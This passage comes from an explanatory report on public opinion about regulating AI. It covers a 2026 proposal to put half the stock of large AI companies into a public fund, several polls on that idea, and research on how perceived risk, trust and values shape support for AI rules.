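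Feeling shut out may affect how people vote more than whether they want rules. UK Compass reports that people who had stopped supporting the governing Labour Party since 2024 were more worried about AI than those who had stayed. Former supporters who still trusted the state to act tended to move to the Greens, while those who did not tended to move to Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. This doesn't show that concern about AI made them leave, because people leave parties for many reasons and those who have lost faith in the government may also be gloomier about technology.

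The pollsters also tested ways of presenting regulation. Only describing it as a way to rein in the power of technology billionaires appealed to both Green and Reform voters. This fits the idea that many people object to who controls AI as much as to what it does. Because the report also advises campaigners on what to say, its figures deserve more confidence than its account of the politics.

### Half the stock in a public fund

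If people feel that AI belongs to billionaires, one response is to give everyone a share. In June 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies in a one-time tax and put it in a public fund. The polling company Verasight asked 1,690 US adults about the idea that month, and 69% supported it (*What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026).

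Verasight randomly split the sample and mentioned Sanders, the left-wing senator behind the bill, to only one half. Overall support was 64% when the question named him, 5 points lower than when it didn't. That difference is about as large as the margin of error for comparing the two halves, so it may be partly or wholly due to chance. Among Republicans, support was 48% with his name and 59% without it. Among Democrats, 82% supported the proposal without his name.

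The size of the majority is less certain, because the question was brief and mentioned no costs. It described a law that would require AI companies to hand half of their shares to a publicly owned fund, according to Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan*. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* objects that asking whether firms should be "forced" to hand over stock gets different answers from asking about the trade-offs. The question used the milder word "require", but the objection about trade-offs still holds. Critics think the plan would discourage investment and drive AI development abroad, and nobody knows how many of the 69% would still agree after hearing that.

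A second poll, Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, found that in almost every group, the most popular way to share the wealth was a cash payment from a tax on AI profits. Only the youngest respondents leaned towards public ownership and similar arrangements. Verasight likewise found that support for the stock transfer was highest, at 81%, among people under 30. Most older supporters may therefore have welcomed the fund for the income rather than for a stake in AI.

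### Whether AI is built on everyone's knowledge

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the public already has a claim to AI because companies trained their models, mostly without permission or payment, on books, songs, journalism, computer code and scientific research that people had produced over generations. He concludes that AI rests on a public resource, and that the public should share the wealth such a resource generates. He compares the fund he proposes with those that Norway and Alaska built from oil.

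The comparison with oil is weaker than it looks, because a barrel of oil can be used only once, while a novel remains in the library after a model has learned from it. Human novelists also learn from earlier books, and they aren't asked to give up half their royalties. Sanders could reply that no novelist reads everything ever written and then competes with all of its authors at once. A harder problem for him is that his fund would belong to Americans, although "the collective knowledge of humanity" belongs to everyone, so a Kenyan journalist whose articles trained the models would get nothing.

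The argument nevertheless appeals to people in many countries. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries for *Built on Shared Knowledge* and asked why anyone should share in AI's benefits. Of these, 46% chose the reason that AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and only 13% chose payment for companies' use of personal data. In Europe, compensation for lost jobs narrowly came first.

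These respondents were mostly young and comfortable online, and they chose from reasons the survey offered, so the figures don't show how strongly anyone held the view. Still, the gap between 46% and 13% suggests that people who want a share think of human knowledge as "ours" more than they think of their own data as "mine". This resembles collective psychological ownership, but of what went into AI rather than of AI itself.

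Whether people feel they own human knowledge or part of AI itself matters for politics, because those who feel the knowledge is theirs could resent the companies that used it. The Fields medallists who protested about AI in mathematics sounded more resentful than proud.

People may not feel that a public fund is theirs either. In the same international survey, 56% of respondents distrusted their government to do what is right. 67% wanted a global AI fund to send cash straight to people, and only 9% preferred government grants or better public services. Legal public ownership would probably do little to make people feel like owners if they expect officials to waste or steal the money.

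### Wanting a share and wanting AI

The 69% who told Verasight they supported the stock transfer can't be counted as supporters of AI, because people with different views of AI could give the same answer. A translator who expects AI to take her job may want a share of the profits to replace her lost income, but would happily give it up if companies stopped building AI. An illustrator may regard the share as payment for pictures that a company copied. An AI enthusiast may simply see it as a promising investment.

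Sanders wants the public to own AI companies partly so that it can restrain them. His fund would hold voting shares and board seats, which the government could use to block harmful decisions. His office's announcement of the bill, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says the American people "must have the ability to slow it down".

Many respondents seem to agree with him. In the Verasight survey, 81% thought the government should have the authority to block the release of an AI system it found risky. Since 69% supported the stock transfer when the question did not name Sanders, at least half of respondents must have held both views.

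Once people have a share, though, their interests may change. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that public ownership would entangle company profits with the public interest. A government that pays for schools with AI dividends has a reason to hesitate before banning a profitable product, and so do the parents of children at those schools. Prospect reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed giving 5% of the company to a public fund. A stake that small would give the public little control but might still give it a reason to want the company to grow.

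The strength of that reason would depend on the sum. If Sanders's fund held $7 trillion and paid out 3% a year, shared equally among about 340 million Americans, each would get roughly $620 a year, about half of what Alaska's oil fund is paying its residents in 2026. That might please people who already like AI, but it would hardly compensate someone for a lost salary. Patrick Schena (2026), who studies sovereign wealth funds, writes in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that owning shares would not by itself make companies pay for the disruption they cause. Politicians would still have to decide how to spend the income.

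An experiment could test whether a promised share makes people more supportive of AI, but the same brief search found none that had done so. The closest is *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), which two economists registered in June 2026. They planned to tell about half of 1,500 participants that AI may increase the returns to owning businesses, software and data centres, and that wealthier households own most of these assets. Participants would then answer questions about inequality and taxes on capital.

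That experiment could show whether people want to tax capital more when they learn that others own it, but not what happens when they are offered capital themselves. The researchers also planned to ask about AI regulation before giving people this information, so the information could not affect those answers.

A more direct experiment would show three groups the same plan for expanding AI. The first group would hear nothing about ownership, the second would be told they would receive a yearly payment, and the third would be told they would receive the same payment and a vote on how the company behaves. Researchers would then ask whether people supported the expansion, what rules they wanted, and whether the company felt like "ours". If the payment alone raised support, money would be enough to explain the increase, but if support rose only when the vote was added, control would matter more.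 The wind studies give some reason to doubt that money would work, because a vague promise of compensation slightly lowered average support for turbines.

### Perceived risk, trust and values

Researchers know more about other causes of support for regulation, of which perceived risk is the most consistent. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 US adults. On scales from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, average support was 4.8 for slowing AI down and 4.7 for banning some kinds of it, such as AI smarter than humans.

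The table shows how much support changed, in standard deviations, when each belief rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same.

| Belief | Slowing AI | Banning some advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is risky | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No clear change |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk mattered about three times as much as any kind of trust. Demographic differences explained 6–8% of the variation in people's answers. Adding trust raised this to 20–28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. Part of the increase from perceived risk may reflect overlap between the questions, since believing that AI could cause human extinction is close to believing that someone should slow it down.

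People who said they trusted governments with AI were *less* likely to want to slow it down (a correlation of −0.28), probably because they also tend to trust companies and AI. The positive effect in the table appears when the analysis compares people with similar trust in companies and in AI. The measure of trust in that analysis also includes whether people think governments have the power to regulate AI, and people who doubt that power would understandably see less point in asking governments to use it.

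Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, but trust in technology firms and in government made no clear difference. The two surveys' results probably differ because their questions were different. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation", and someone who trusts OpenAI can agree with that while opposing a slowdown. Their survey was also more recent and covered seven countries. In the UK Compass survey, 80% of respondents distrusted the government's ability to control AI but 85% still wanted stronger laws, which shows how weak the link between trust and support for regulation can be.

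When Lundgren and Tallberg's participants chose between sets of rules, they cared most about safety. Rules that put safety ahead of innovation were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than rules that did the opposite, about four times the effect of putting governments in charge instead of companies. The preference for safety was stronger among people who expected AI to affect them personally. Participants therefore seem to have cared more about the rules' purpose than about who was in charge, which is a reason not to expect ownership to have a large effect on public support.

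Left-right ideology is a poor predictor of support for AI regulation. It made no clear difference in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, and NatCen, which runs the British Social Attitudes survey, found support equally high on the left and the right. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people's judgment of whether existing EU rules were adequate predicted their support much better than ideology did.

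Deeper values may still affect support for AI. In a 2021 survey of 3,524 US adults, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues found that attitudes to AI depended on individualism, egalitarianism, a general dislike of risk and scepticism about technology (*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, 2022). Egalitarianism is the closest of these to the complaint that AI is "not for us", since egalitarians object to unequal wealth and power whether or not AI is involved.

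They also found that people who expected more benefit from AI were more supportive of using it, but no more or less supportive of regulating it. If a promised share works like other benefits, it might make people more willing to see hospitals and offices use AI without making them want fewer rules. A company that gave away stock in the hope of lighter regulation might therefore not get it.

Self-interest does matter to views on regulation, however. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko gave people information about how technology would affect work. According to Bullock and colleagues' summary, a focus on job losses raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. The fear of losing a job may affect people's views more than the hope of a dividend.

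### How opinion stands, and what ownership could add

Support for regulating AI has grown as the technology has improved. In the UK, it rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024–25, according to a series of surveys that UK Compass cites. In another UK poll in late 2025, 89% said safety should take priority over speed. In the Verasight survey of June 2026, 89% of Americans wanted AI companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. In the same survey, 49% thought the government should have the final say when it disagrees with an AI company about safety, and 15% thought the company should.

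All of these polls predate the mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026, which could have made people more excited about AI, more anxious to slow it down, or both. Opposition to local data centres was still rising that summer, but it is a poor measure of what people think of AI's achievements.

Support for some rules is already near 90%, so a sense of ownership can't raise it much further. Ownership could matter more for divisive questions, such as whether to slow AI down, who should control it and whether the NHS should share patient data with technology companies. UK Compass found the British public split almost evenly on sharing patient data. Someone who thinks of NHS records as "ours" might refuse to share them with an American company but agree to let a public laboratory use them.

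Adding a question about ownership to the next survey would not settle whether feeling ownership of AI affects political support for it. People who feel that AI is theirs probably also see it as less risky and trust it more, so ownership would predict support even if it had no effect of its own. Adjusting statistically for risk and trust could hide a real effect. If ownership increases support by making AI seem less threatening, adjusting for perceived risk would remove that effect from the results.

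Researchers would learn more by creating a sense of ownership and measuring its effects. A city about to introduce an AI service, such as one that plans bus routes, could invite randomly chosen residents to set its goals and reject proposals they disliked. Other residents would get the same service without a say. A few months later, researchers could ask both groups whether they felt the service was theirs, how risky they thought AI was, and how they would vote on expanding the service.
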